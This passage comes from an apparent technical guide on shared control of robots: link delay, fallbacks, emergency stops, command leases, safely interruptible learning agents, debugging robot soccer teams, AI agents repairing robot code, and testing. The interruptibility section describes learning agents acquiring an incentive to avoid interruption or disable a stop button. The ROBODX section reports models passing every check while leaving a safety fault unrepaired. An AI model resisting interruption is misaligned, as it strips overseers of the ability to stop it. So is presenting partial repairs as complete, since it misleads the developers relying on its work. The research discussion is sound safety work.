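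- *ExtremControl* (2026) tested a humanoid that copied its operator's movements with a delay of 54 milliseconds. With added delay, it returned 20 per cent of ping-pong balls instead of 80 per cent, and stacking cubes took 10.1 seconds instead of 7.6. There were ten trials per task.
- *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports that people took longer to reach a 2 cm target as the added delay rose from 0 to 200 milliseconds. They overshot, waited for the picture and corrected back. Below a total delay of about 100 milliseconds, further reductions made little difference.

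No single limit suits every task, since the delay that ruined ping-pong only slowed the stacking of cubes. For driving, a designer can estimate the effect from the distance d that the robot needs to stop:

d = v(R + L) + v²/2b

Here v is the speed, R the operator's reaction time, L the delay around the loop and b the braking rate. With R at 0.2 seconds and b at 1 m/s², the highest safe speed when an obstacle comes into view 1 m ahead is about 1.2 m/s without a delay and 1.0 m/s with a delay of 0.3 seconds.

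The operator's computer can hide some of the delay by keeping a local model of the scene that responds at once. In *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 people each performed five remote ultrasound scans. With a preview image from such a model, their completion times and effort did not differ significantly between no delay and a delay of 500 milliseconds. Fifteen people are too few to prove that the delay did no harm. The method also depends on an accurate model, which is easier to keep for a patient lying still than for a soccer field with moving opponents. An operator with a slow link to a soccer robot would do better to switch from the joystick to waypoints.

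### When the link fails

A robot needs a way to detect that commands have stopped arriving, and a fallback for when that happens. *Robot Services*, part of Boston Dynamics' documentation for its four-legged robot Spot, encourages developers to send short-lived commands and keep renewing them, so that the robot stops if their program fails. If a program sends ten commands a second and each is valid for 0.3 seconds, the robot can miss two in a row without stopping. If the link fails while the robot is walking at 2 m/s, it travels 0.6 m after the last command before it starts to stop.

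| Fallback | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and cut power | The machine is stable without power and people may be close | A legged robot falls, and an arm may drop its load |
| Hold position | The outage is likely to be short and the robot is not in the way | The battery runs down, and a legged robot still needs working balance software |
| Return | The robot knows its position and has a clear route to a place with a signal | The route or the position is out of date |
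| Continue alone | The robot can do the task unaided and its mistakes are harmless | Nobody can correct it |

For each option, the designer should ask what happens if the link never returns, and whether the option relies on the part that has failed. A robot that has lost track of its position as well as its link cannot safely go back. A robot can also use several fallbacks in sequence. A soccer robot might stand still for two seconds and then resume autonomous play, while an inspection robot might wait a minute and then go back to where it last had a signal.

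If the Predator lost its control link, its fallback was to fly a preset loop until the link came back. If it didn't, the aircraft would run out of fuel and crash somewhere on the loop. The NTSB found that the planners had not given enough thought to keeping the route away from populated areas, and that pilots did not fully understand where the aircraft would go. It recommended that the fallback include a safe place to crash.

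A handover can also leave the wrong fallback in force. In May 2017 a US Air Force crew took over an MQ-9, a related aircraft, to land it. The new crew had to replace the previous crew's emergency route with its own, and the pilot believed that this had worked. The Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* concluded that the attempt had failed. The pilot's only check was a brief on-screen message showing that the station was transmitting the route. When radio interference cut the link 22 minutes after the handover, the aircraft followed the previous crew's route away from the airfield and eventually ran out of fuel. A robot can prevent this mistake by sending its stored fallback back to the operator for confirmation.

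### Emergency stops, protective stops and enabling devices

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in February 2025. It has two parts, one for the robot and one for its installation. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU listed both parts in September 2026 as harmonised standards, so a manufacturer that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal safety requirements. The second part gives each safety function a default performance level, a grade from a to e for how reliably it must work.

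| Function | What triggers it | What stops | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | All hazardous functions of the machine | c |
| Protective stop | Typically a safety device, such as a light barrier | The hazardous functions that the device guards | d |
| Enabling function | A person lets go of a switch they must hold while the robot moves | The same as a protective stop | d |

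The emergency stop has the lowest grade, probably because people press it only when something has already gone wrong, whereas workers rely on protective stops every time they walk up to the machine. The enabling switch suits somebody who has to work close to a moving robot. It usually has three positions, and the robot moves only in the middle one, so a person who panics can stop the robot by either letting go or squeezing hard.

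The new edition also requires a normal stop, such as for the end of a shift, partly so that people do not use the emergency stop as an off switch. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) has separate clauses on a single point of control and on restarting. Releasing the stop button should not set the robot moving. Before a soccer robot resumes, its operator should check that nobody is near it, and its software should discard old commands, update the world model and go through the handover steps again.

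All of these functions assume that a robot without power is safe, which is not true of a robot that needs power to stay upright. Spot cuts its motor power if a registered stop device fails to check in on time, and Boston Dynamics warns that an abrupt cut makes the robot drop. Developers can choose a setting that lowers the robot to the ground first. This is gentler but depends on the balance software, which may be what has failed. A designer could give the robot a few seconds to sit, then cut the power whether or not it has sat down. Larger robots are more dangerous when they fall. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, give an average height of 163 cm and weight of 66 kg for current humanoids and warn that one could trap a child or an elderly person as it falls.

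BSI, the British standards body, notes that existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover the hazards of mobile robots that balance actively. Novanta, a company in the working group for a new standard, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 and should take three years. In 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. It therefore seems to cover a robot that alternates between joystick control and autonomy, but not a humanoid playing soccer in a public hall. Prather and Keller consider stability the area that most urgently needs tests and safety criteria.

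### Who may command the robot

A stranger who can send commands to a robot can cause as much harm as a faulty program, and Prather and Keller list malicious control among the risks of humanoids. The robot should therefore check who sent each command and whether that person has permission to give it. A signed command can include the operator's identity, the robot's name, a serial number and an expiry time. The robot can then reject forgeries, commands meant for another robot, and old commands that someone has recorded and resent.

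Checking a command's address and expiry time can prevent accidents. Williams describes a US Army Shadow drone that landed badly, after which its crew sent it a command to shut off its engine. The drone's damaged antenna did not receive the command, which stayed pending in the control station. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow in the air, the station sent the command to that drone, and it crashed. These checks would have stopped the second drone from acting on the command.

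If several authorised people are present, the robot also needs an order of precedence. Spot uses a lease, a numbered token that gives one program at a time the right to command the robot or a part of it, such as the arm. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, the robot rejects commands that carry an older lease. The program must keep renewing its lease, and if it goes too long without doing so, another program may acquire it. A separate command takes the lease by force, and only a person who knows what they are interrupting should use it.

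Other software can make this distinction less clear. In a tool by DroneDeploy, the "acquire" command takes the lease even if another program is using it, but Boston Dynamics' "acquire" command works only when the lease is free. An operator used to one could easily misjudge the other. It would be safer to let anybody at the practice field stop the robot, but only the current operator move it and only a named supervisor take control by force.

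A lease lists the programs that have held it, which helps with debugging but does not identify the people using them. A fuller record would include each command, who sent it and when, and whether the robot accepted it. Rejected commands should be recorded because they may be the first sign that two operators are in conflict or that an outsider is trying to gain access. Operators should not be able to edit the record of their own commands.

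### Overriding a robot that learns

If a robot is still learning, an override can change its later behaviour as well as its current movements. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wants the boxes brought in. A robot could also learn to prevent interruptions, for instance by disabling the stop button.

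They propose treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's actions, so that it is not part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether this works depends on how the agent updates its estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for taking action a in situation s. Two common methods update it towards different targets:

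Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

In both Q-learning and Sarsa, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount for later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses a′, the action the agent actually takes next, even if a person has forced it.

If we ignore the discount and any later rewards, Q-learning gives going outside the warehouse a value of 1 however often people interrupt, because the best action outside is to carry a box. Sarsa averages the interrupted and uninterrupted trips and gets 0.5, so the robot learns to sort boxes instead. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also repaired Sarsa by replacing a′ in the update with an action the agent would have chosen itself.

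The guarantee depends on two demanding conditions: the agent must be able to reach every situation from every other, and it must keep trying every action. Interruptions that always succeed can prevent this, so the proof assumes that the button sometimes fails, but less and less often. In one version, the chance that a press works at step t is 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the robot would still ignore about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. An emergency stop that fails by design is unacceptable in practice, so the guarantee does not strictly cover a robot whose operator always stops it in the same situation.

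The result also assumes that the designer has chosen the right rewards, and it does not cover every learning method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods, which engineers often use to train walking robots, are not safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, where the robot should prepare for the stop, for example by putting down what it is carrying. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together.

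Training on people's judgements can also remove the incentive. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent in a small simulated grid learned from feedback on clips of its behaviour. It could press a button that removed the risk of interruption, but the feedback never favoured a clip showing it press the button. After 50 queries, the trained agent did not press the button in any of 100 repeated trials. This protection depends on the supervisor recognising evasion, which is much easier in a grid than in a recording of a real robot.

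If a robot's policy doesn't change during use, the problem appears only when developers retrain it on recordings of an operator's corrections. Such corrections are valuable because they show what to do in situations the robot handled badly. They are also a biased sample, since they come only from moments when somebody was watching and disagreed with the robot. If the operator took three seconds to react before taking over, the recording of those seconds shows the robot making the mistake, and a policy trained to imitate the whole recording would learn the mistake along with the correction.

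Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If the warehouse team deleted every run that ended in rain, for example, the robot would have no data on wet ground. The recorded corrections may also contain overshoots and pauses, which *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* attributes to delay in the link. A robot that imitates them may hesitate even when it works without a delay. If the log marks who was in control at each moment and how long the delay was, developers can limit these effects by leaving out or relabeling the affected seconds and keeping the rest of the run.

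## Finding out why a robot acted as it did

A log that marks who was in control also helps a developer find out why a robot made a mistake. The cause may come well before the mistake people notice. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* cites research in which the most frequent failure of agent programs, choosing the wrong action, came from faults in a much earlier state. For example, a soccer robot may walk away from the ball because its position estimate went wrong ten seconds earlier.

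A developer can work back to the cause in five steps:

1. Find the moment when the behaviour first went wrong, using a video of the match, and check who was in control.
2. Replay the robot's log from several seconds before that moment.
3. Compare what the robot believed with what was true, in the order in which the software works: what it detected, where it placed itself and the ball, what it chose to do, and how it moved.
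4. Stop at the first layer where the two differ.
5. Correct that one value, leave the rest alone, and repeat the decision.

The order matters because each layer uses the previous layer's results, so an early error makes later layers look faulty too. The last step tests the explanation. If the robot makes the same choice with the corrected value, the error did not cause the mistake by itself.

### A robot that walks away from the ball

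Suppose a robot in a practice match turns its back on a ball 2 m away. If an operator's click was still in effect, the click explains the turn. Otherwise, there are four main possible causes.

| Suspect | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Vision | The ball is visible in the camera picture, but the software marked nothing, or marked a white shoe as the ball |
| Localisation | The robot has the ball's distance and direction right, but its own position on the field wrong |
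| Role choice | Both positions are right, but the robot left the ball to a teammate who was further away |
| Motion | The software ordered a walk to the ball, and the robot went somewhere else |

In a constructed example, the robot stands at the 0 m mark on a line along the field, the ball is at 2 m and a teammate is at 5 m. The robot nearest the ball should take it, so this robot should go. However, its position estimate wrongly puts it at 2 m. It detects the ball 2 m ahead and so places it at 4 m, only 1 m from the teammate. It therefore leaves the ball to the teammate and walks to a supporting position.

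The code that chose the role worked correctly with the numbers it received, though a developer who looked only at the decision would suspect it. The first difference between what the robot believed and the truth is the robot's own position. The developer corrects it to 0 m and has the software recalculate the ball's position. The result is now 2 m, which is 3 m from the teammate, and the robot chooses to go. To find out why the robot's position was wrong, the developer can then check whether the software had detected the field lines correctly. If it had not, the fault began in vision.

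A replay can test only the first changed decision. The recorded pictures come from a robot that walked away, so they do not show what its camera would have seen on the way to the ball. The developer needs a simulator or another practice match to find out whether the corrected robot would have reached the ball.

### Why a breakpoint does not work

Programmers usually investigate a fault with a breakpoint, a marked line where the program halts so they can read its variables. If a robot's program halts during a soccer match, the ball keeps rolling, and a two-legged robot may fall. A robot that sends 500 joint commands a second skips 5,000 of them in a ten-second halt. Its teammates stop receiving its messages and may take over its job, so the developer is no longer studying the situation in which the fault occurred. Running the match again seldom helps, because it usually unfolds differently.

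Printing values on the screen is not much better. Stoecker and Visser point out in *Visualizing and Debugging Complex Multi-Agent Soccer Scenes in Real Time* that agents act within milliseconds, so the text scrolls past too fast to read. Saving it for later produces huge files that are hard to match to events on the field. In RoboCup's 2D simulation, 22 agents each act 10 times a second, or 132,000 decisions in ten minutes. Each agent also sees only part of the field, so a developer watching from above cannot tell what information it had.

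### Asking an agent for its reasons

Riley, Stone and Veloso addressed this problem in *Layered Disclosure* after failing to work out why their simulated players, the 1998 team CMUnited-98, acted as they did. When a player kicked the ball towards its own goal, it might have been wrong about its own position or the ball's, or it might have meant to kick the ball there.

Their solution was to have each agent write short notes to a log as it plays, each with a time and a level from 1 to 50. Levels 1 to 10 cover the agent's broad goals, 11 to 20 its choice of action, 21 to 30 the details of that action, 31 to 40 its internal state, and 41 to 50 what it perceived. The developer can stop the replay at any point, pick a player, and choose how deep to look. Agents can also show the notes on screen during play. The Boss's buttons serve a similar purpose by showing the calculation behind a score.

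The deeper levels contain facts that a list of actions leaves out. If an agent acts only when a variable x is above 45, a developer can infer from the action that x was above 45, but may need to know whether it was 46 or 10,000.

The log must also line up with a recording of the match. Simulated players have a fairly accurate shared clock. For physical robots, Riley and colleagues suggest lights that flash in a known sequence, so the developer can match the video to the log.

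In one of their cases, two defenders seemed to be passing the ball back and forth in front of their own goal. The upper levels of the log showed that neither was trying to pass, although the passing code was the obvious suspect. Player 2 was sensibly clearing the ball, and player 5 was trying to dribble upfield but kicked the ball backwards. The deeper levels showed that player 5 had rejected its estimate of the ball's velocity and calculated a new one from the ball's last two positions. The new estimate was wrong because the ball had bounced off the player between those positions. The developers then restricted the use of that method.

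In the other case, two well-placed defenders failed to catch an attacker. The top level alone was enough to find the problem. In 36 steps, or 3.6 seconds, one defender switched between attacking and defending modes 11 times and the other 10 times. Each mode sent the player to a different spot, so both wasted time turning. The log also showed that they were often unsure which team had the ball, and this affected their choice of mode.

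Riley and colleagues credit the tool with several improvements to their 1999 team, which won the championship with a combined score of 110–0, though the score does not show how much the tool contributed. The tool's main weakness is that developers have to decide in advance what to record, so the log may omit a cause that nobody thought of. The first version also displayed only one agent at a time, which made faults in teamwork harder to follow.

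### Drawing beliefs over the true field

Text is a poor way to show that a robot is wrong about an opponent's position. Scerri, Coradeschi and Törne, in *A User Oriented System for Developing Behavior Based Agents*, had already built a window that drew the field live as one agent perceived it. In their example, this window shows the player in open space, while the simulator's own display shows another player right beside it. The developer had to compare the two windows by eye.

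The visual debugger in Reis and Lau's *FC Portugal Team Description* drew a selected player's beliefs over the true positions, which it took from the simulator's record of a finished match. It also showed the player's field of view, best pass and confidence in each position. It kept the levels of layered disclosure, so the developer could choose how much to draw. From changes in the true positions, it also inferred which commands the players had probably given.

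When the notes in the log were not enough, Reis and Lau used an offline client they had built, which reruns a player's program on exactly the messages and timer signals it received in the match. The rerun doesn't have to happen in real time, so the developer can use an ordinary debugger with breakpoints. The method requires a complete record of the program's inputs, including any random numbers. In FC Portugal's players, only the search for a powerful kick used random numbers. A physical robot's run is harder to repeat exactly, because its threads may also exchange data in a slightly different order.

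RoboViz, from the University of Miami, brought such drawings to live matches in the 3D simulation league. Its first prototype showed only what the agents believed, and developers had to compare it with a separate picture of the true state. Stoecker and Visser report in *RoboViz* (2012) that this worked badly when the two differed, which is when a developer most needs the comparison, so they redesigned the tool to draw both in one scene.

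Each agent sends simple commands over the network to draw lines, circles, spheres or text, so a programmer can display a new algorithm without changing RoboViz. Every drawing has a name, such as one for player 1's path planning. The drawings of two full teams would cover the field, so the user can hide all except those whose names match a pattern.

Users can also run experiments by moving the ball or a player with the mouse. In one example, they moved a player without warning. Its candidate positions, drawn as dots, scattered over the field and then gathered where it stood, and the time this took showed how fast the player could recover from being lost. The 2012 version did not save the drawings, so a developer who missed something live could not replay it with the player's beliefs shown. Developers have continued the program in a separate version, also called *RoboViz*, with major improvements.

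### Watching the state machines

*XABSL*, by Loetzsch, Risler and Jüngel, made the behaviour layer easier to inspect by changing the language developers write it in. XABSL describes behaviour as a hierarchy of small state machines, called options. Each state can activate one option below it, so at any moment the active options form a single path from the most general decision down to a basic movement. When a robot goes to a ball, the path might run from "handle ball" through "approach and turn" to "approach ball" and "walk". A typical team of four-legged robots used 50 to 80 options, but the developer has to read only the few on the path.

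XABSL's monitoring tools display this path while the robot plays, along with the values used in each decision. The developer can also start a single option by hand. If the robot walks to the ball properly when the developer starts "approach ball", the fault probably lies in the decision to activate that option or in the information used to make it. If the robot still goes the wrong way, the developer can check the option itself, its inputs or the motion software instead of the strategy.

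A separate profiler plots how long each state lasted, which would make CMUnited-99's flickering defenders obvious. The language also gives developers a way to fix the flickering. Each state has its own rules for leaving it, so a developer can require stronger evidence to abandon a choice than to keep it. The same ball position can then lead to different choices depending on what the robot was doing before, so a developer who repeats a decision has to restore the robot's earlier state as well as its sensor data.

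### Replaying a B-Human log

B-Human uses one program, SimRobot, to simulate robots, connect to physical ones and replay their logs. In the 2026 code release, a robot starts logging when it enters the game's ready state and stops when the game finishes. According to B-Human's *Logging*, the log contains compressed camera pictures, timing data, annotations that mark particular moments, and whichever values the developers have listed.

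When SimRobot replays a log, it uses the values recorded there and has the robot's ordinary software calculate the rest. A developer can therefore run a new ball-tracking method on the pictures from yesterday's match. But if the log also contains the robot's decision, SimRobot will repeat it. To test a correction, the developer has to have the software calculate the decision again instead of reading it from the log.

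B-Human's *SimRobot*, a manual from January 2026 that still describes the team's previous robot, the NAO, lists displays that match the four suspects:

- **Vision:** the image view draws the detected ball, lines and obstacles over the camera picture.
- **Localisation:** the field view draws the robot's estimates of its own position and the ball's.
- **Role choice:** the behaviour view lists the active options and skills and the state of each.
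- **Motion:** the joint view sets the requested angles beside the measured ones, with temperatures and loads.

The developer can double-click an annotation to jump to that moment, then step through the log one frame at a time. A "set" command keeps overwriting a value until the developer stops it, so it could hold the constructed robot's position at 0 m. The command works only for values that the programmers have exposed in the code.

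SimRobot can also narrow down the cause of a fault that occurs in simulation. In one mode, the simulator replaces the vision software and supplies detections directly. In another, it supplies the true world model as well. If the robot walks to the ball in the first mode but not with its own vision, the developer should check the vision software. If it walks away from the ball even with a true world model, the cause must be in a later stage, either behaviour or motion.

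A robot's log from a physical match contains only the robot's own estimates of the world, so developers need another source, usually a video, to find out what actually happened. Berlin United's *Tools for Data Driven Research and Development in RoboCup* covers videos, network traffic and the logs of individual robots. Developers need all three to explain a fault in teamwork, such as two robots each leaving the ball to the other after a message is lost.

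A robot can no longer write to its log after its main program crashes. On B-Human's physical robots, a second program monitors the main one. If the main program fails, the second program puts the robot into a damping mode and saves a trace of what the software was executing. The developers can use this trace to find the code that failed.

### Tools for robots in general

Most of these tools belong to one team or one league, but the Robot Operating System (ROS) has more general ones. Despite its name, ROS is a set of open-source libraries and tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. In ROS, a robot's software consists of separate programs, called nodes, which exchange messages on named channels. Developers can record the messages with a tool called rosbag and play them back later, draw them in 3D with RViz, and use rqt_graph to see which nodes are connected. These tools work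 for a warehouse truck as well as a soccer robot, because they depend only on the message types.

The recordings contain only what the nodes send. If a vision node sends only its best guess at the ball's position, the recording will not contain the candidates it rejected. If developers want the reasons behind a decision, the nodes still have to publish them, as Riley and colleagues' agents did.

*Ark* (Dierking, Mower and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer framework for robots that learn. The framework is written mainly in Python and can exchange data with ROS. It has the same structure of nodes and channels, with built-in tools for recording and inspecting messages. One setting switches the same program between a simulator and a physical robot. If a fault appears only on the physical robot, the developer can concentrate on what differs, such as sensors, motors and timing.

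Ark gives a learned policy the latest message on each channel, but the channels may run at different rates. If a camera sends ten pictures a second, the latest picture may be almost 0.1 seconds older than the joint angles. A robot moving at 2 m/s covers almost 20 cm in that time, so the combination can be wrong even if every message is correct. This fault is easy to overlook, and to find it a developer has to compare the messages' time stamps as well as their values.

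### AI systems that repair robot software

AI coding agents can now do part of this work. *ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) tested how well they diagnose and repair faults in a simulated robot's navigation software. A generator adds one or two faults to correct code, choosing from 143 kinds of small edit. The agent receives the faulty code, a description of the symptoms and a simulator. A hidden checker then runs tests, sends the repaired robot on 21 missions the agent has never seen, and verifies that the robot's path stays the same when the whole scene is moved and rotated.

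In one task with two faults, the first made the robot steer back to its route ten times too weakly, and the robot failed six of the 21 missions. The second removed a speed cap that slowed the robot during turns. This caused no failures by itself, because a robot that steers properly turns quickly enough, but the two faults together caused 16 failures. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the steering and passed every check without restoring the speed cap. Dan calls a defect like the missing cap a quiet fault.

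Faults that go unnoticed matter for shared control because time limits, safety stops and fallbacks act only when something else fails. A repaired robot can drive perfectly through every test even with a fault in the code that should stop it when the link is lost.

In a separate test, the models could not see the code and had to use measurements of the faulty robot to pick the cause from a list. The table covers the four newest models on the 94 tasks Dan analysed, 50 of which had two faults.

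| Model | Two-fault repairs that passed, of 50 | Passing repairs that removed both faults | Causes named from measurements, of 94 | Causes named when also given simulated results, of 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 17 | 38 | 94 |
| GPT 6.1 | 49 | 25 | 36 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48 | 26 | 30 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 | 9 | 27 | 89 |

The third column makes the repairs look worse than they were. Opus left 32 faults in place, all of them quiet, and 18 of these were settings whose correct value wasn't in the instructions. The prompt also asked for minimal fixes. When Dan removed that request, Opus removed both faults in 24 of 50 repairs, but the number of repairs that restored the original code in both places did not increase.

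The last two columns compare simulated results with the models' own predictions of what each measurement would have been under each possible cause. The models almost never failed when given the simulated results, but did no better with their own predictions than with none. Opus made the underlying mistake in the speed-cap task, where it measured a top speed of 0.6 m/s, the rated limit, on a long straight and concluded that the cap was in place. But another line of code also limited the speed, so the measurement would have been the same without the cap. Before ruling out a cause, a developer should work out what the measurement would be if that cause were present, and run the simulator if the answer is not obvious.

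The simulated results behind the near-perfect scores matched the faulty robot exactly, and a plain text comparison would have found the answer in all 94 tasks. No simulator reproduces a worn joint or a slippery field that precisely, so these high scores do not mean that a simulator would solve diagnosis on a physical robot. The low scores also have a weakness, because nobody told the models that a cause could consist of two faults.

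Dan also tested the models on 97 real bugs that had already been fixed in three open-source projects, the ArduPilot autopilot and the ROS packages Nav2 and tf2. Opus repaired 88, GPT 6.1 and Sonnet 85 each, and Haiku 74. Repairs counted as successful if they passed the projects' own tests, which could have missed faults without obvious symptoms, and the models may have seen some of the original fixes in training. The results justify asking an agent for a repair, provided a developer also checks the safety code that never runs in ordinary driving.

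### What the tools leave out

None of these tools can explain why a learned policy chose an action. A developer can replay the inputs to B-Human's walking network, read its outputs, and change one input to see whether the output changes. This might show that the robot stumbles whenever it turns above a certain speed. But the network has no named steps between its inputs and outputs, so the developer cannot find a reason to check and correct, as they could with the notes on player 5's velocity estimate. The usual remedy is to retrain the network or keep the robot out of situations where it fails.

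Logging can also change the behaviour it records, because it uses the same processor as the robot's decisions. B-Human limits this effect by writing the file in a separate low-priority thread, which uses whatever processor time is left. Data waits in a memory buffer of about 2.4 GB, and when the buffer is full, the robot drops the next frames from the log. Uncompressed camera pictures would fill the buffer in under two minutes. Gaps are therefore most likely when the robot has been busy for a while, which may be when the fault occurs.

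Sending full pictures to a developer's computer avoids the buffer, but B-Human warns that it can slow the robot too much to work in real time. If the robot reacts late only while it is being recorded, the developer may look for a fault that does not exist in matches. B-Human's *Debugging Support* also notes that the version of the software built for games on the NAO left out the debugging functions, so a fault that depends on timing may appear in a match and vanish when the developer connects to investigate. Since the logs include timing data, the developer can record one run with a short list of values and another with a long list, and compare how long each cycle took.

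## Testing a robot team and its changes of control

After correcting a fault, a developer has to check that the correction works and has not broken anything else. A practice match needs a full set of working robots, and the situation that caused the fault may not come up. It makes sense to start with the test that could reveal the fault using the fewest resources, and to move on to one that needs more only when the robot passes.

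| Test | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One component | Wrong calculations and missing checks | Faults in how components work together |
| Recorded data | Errors in reading real camera pictures | The consequences of acting differently from the recording |
| A simulated situation | Wrong decisions and failed changes of control | Situations nobody thought of |
| A full simulated match | Faults that build up over time or involve several robots | Errors in the simulator's physics, cameras or radio |
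| One real robot | Falls, slipping feet, overheating and delays | Faults in teamwork |
| The real team | Lost messages, and combinations of problems | Rare situations and small differences in strength |

For example, a developer can test the component that rejects expired commands by giving it a command that was valid for 0.3 seconds and is now 0.4 seconds old. The test takes milliseconds. On a real robot, a fault in this component would appear only when the network happened to deliver a command late.

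Soccer teams already have tools for most of these stages. For example, developers can use B-Human's SimRobot to run the same decision code at each stage before a practice match. Researchers have studied some stages more than others. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues reviewed 247 papers on robot testing in *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) and found 43 on simulation and 13 on real-world tests, but only three on testing single units of code and seven on testing whether components work together.

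### Faults between components

Components can pass their own tests and still fail when they interact. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found 364 interaction bugs in ten open-source projects and studied a random sample of 121. Of these, 83 arose between programs on the robot, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its surroundings. Errors in how components were connected caused 23 of the 121. For instance, one program may publish laser readings under one name while another listens for them under a different name.

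Some of their examples involve changes of control. In one, pressing "cancel" crashed the control software, so the robot kept moving after hitting an obstacle. An unhandled error left another robot following its last speed command. In a third case, the software assigned the same joint to several controllers, and control failed. A test that only checks whether a robot can start and finish a task would miss the cancel fault.

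Other faults take time to appear. Chen and colleagues describe a program that never discarded unanswered requests, which piled up and used ever more memory. A robot that asks an inattentive operator for help could develop the same fault, and a ten-second test would not reveal it. Steinbauer (2013), in *A Survey about Faults of Robots Used in RoboCup*, found that memory leaks, wrong settings and late responses were the most common causes of the software faults that soccer teams reported.

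Robots that rely on AI models have these ordinary faults as well as new ones. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, examined 885 bugs from 80 projects. The most common symptom was a software crash (170 cases). Others included unreliable output from the AI model (104), unexpected movement, such as a jittering arm (89), and conflicts or collisions (42).

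Developers can find many errors in the connections between a robot's programs before they start the robot. *Modeling Components and Connections in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sanborn, Kenchannavar and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that draws the connections a set of programs would make once launched. The tool works with ROS 1, whose official support ended in 2025, so a team with newer software needs an equivalent.

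### How much a simulator can find

*Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) examined 228 bugs that developers had fixed in the ArduPilot autopilot. Only 10 depended on physical hardware, although many developers believe that robot faults appear only on hardware, and the researchers had expected the same. Twenty-two depended on surroundings such as wind, and 13 on simultaneous events. However, 81 appeared only with particular settings, so a simulator that always runs the default settings could miss more than a third of the bugs.

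These figures probably overstate how well simulation finds bugs. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that simple bugs may dominate their sample because they are easier to report and fix. *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* found that public bug records understated how common and serious sensor faults were. An autopilot is also easier to simulate than a walking robot, which depends on the grip of its feet and the wear in its joints. If developers trained the walking policy in a simulator, tests in the same simulator will repeat the simulator's errors.

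*A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, 2020) found that 85 per cent of the robotics developers it surveyed used simulation for testing. Their obstacles included the gap between simulation and reality, results that were hard to reproduce, and the cost of running simulators.

Simulation is therefore better suited to testing decisions and changes of control than to testing movement. A rule that returns control to the robot when the link fails is ordinary program logic, so a simulator can show whether it takes effect. Whether the robot then stays on its feet while slowing down has to be tested on a physical robot.

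A simulator can also reveal faults only in the situations that somebody simulates. The ExoMars lander crashed in 2016, at a cost of about $350 million. When investigators simulated the same circumstances afterward, the lander crashed in the simulation too.

### Repeating the tests after every change

A regression test checks that something that used to work still works. In 2018, according to Timperley and colleagues, the ArduPilot project ran such tests automatically on every change to its code. The test placed a simulated vehicle at a fixed spot, sent it a series of manual commands, then switched it to autonomous mode for a planned mission, so every run included a change of control. The simulation ran at ten times normal speed. According to ArduPilot's documentation, its automatic tester uses the same built-in simulator.

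The test program must check that each command has the expected result within the time allowed. Timperley and colleagues built a tool called Houston that checks both. It can detect a bug that occurs when an operator arms a copter, which readies its motors for flight, while it is already armed. Once the operator disarms the copter, it can never be armed again. Houston sends the commands arm, arm, disarm, arm, and the last one fails. The sequence is short and needs no wind or obstacles, but a tester who sends only sensible commands would not try it.

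Few open-source projects test so systematically. *Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 controllers, the programs that drive a robot's motors, in 141 ROS projects. It found simulator files in 78 cases, tests of single units in 18 and tests of combined components in 7. Only one project had predefined scenarios that a developer could repeat, and 51 showed no sign of testing. Some of those teams may have tested on hardware without recording it in the public files. The study also excluded robots that people steer by joystick, so it provides little evidence about tests of manual control.

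It helps to report test results separately for each kind of situation. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports a pilot study at ANYbotics, a maker of four-legged inspection robots. One navigation system succeeded in 40.3 per cent of 429 simulated tests, but its success rate was 75.0 per cent among cylinders and 23.1 per cent in L-shaped corridors. A later version could improve the overall success rate while getting worse in corridors.

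Regression tests matter more now that AI agents repair robot code, because these agents can leave faults that are hard to notice, as Dan found. For example, a test that cuts the operator's link would expose a missing fallback.

### Taking control to set up a test

Adjustable autonomy lets a developer create a rare situation instead of waiting for it. To test how a defender responds to an opponent in its path, the developer can steer a robot from the other team there and leave the defender fully autonomous. The defender needs no special test code, and the developer can try a slightly different position each time.

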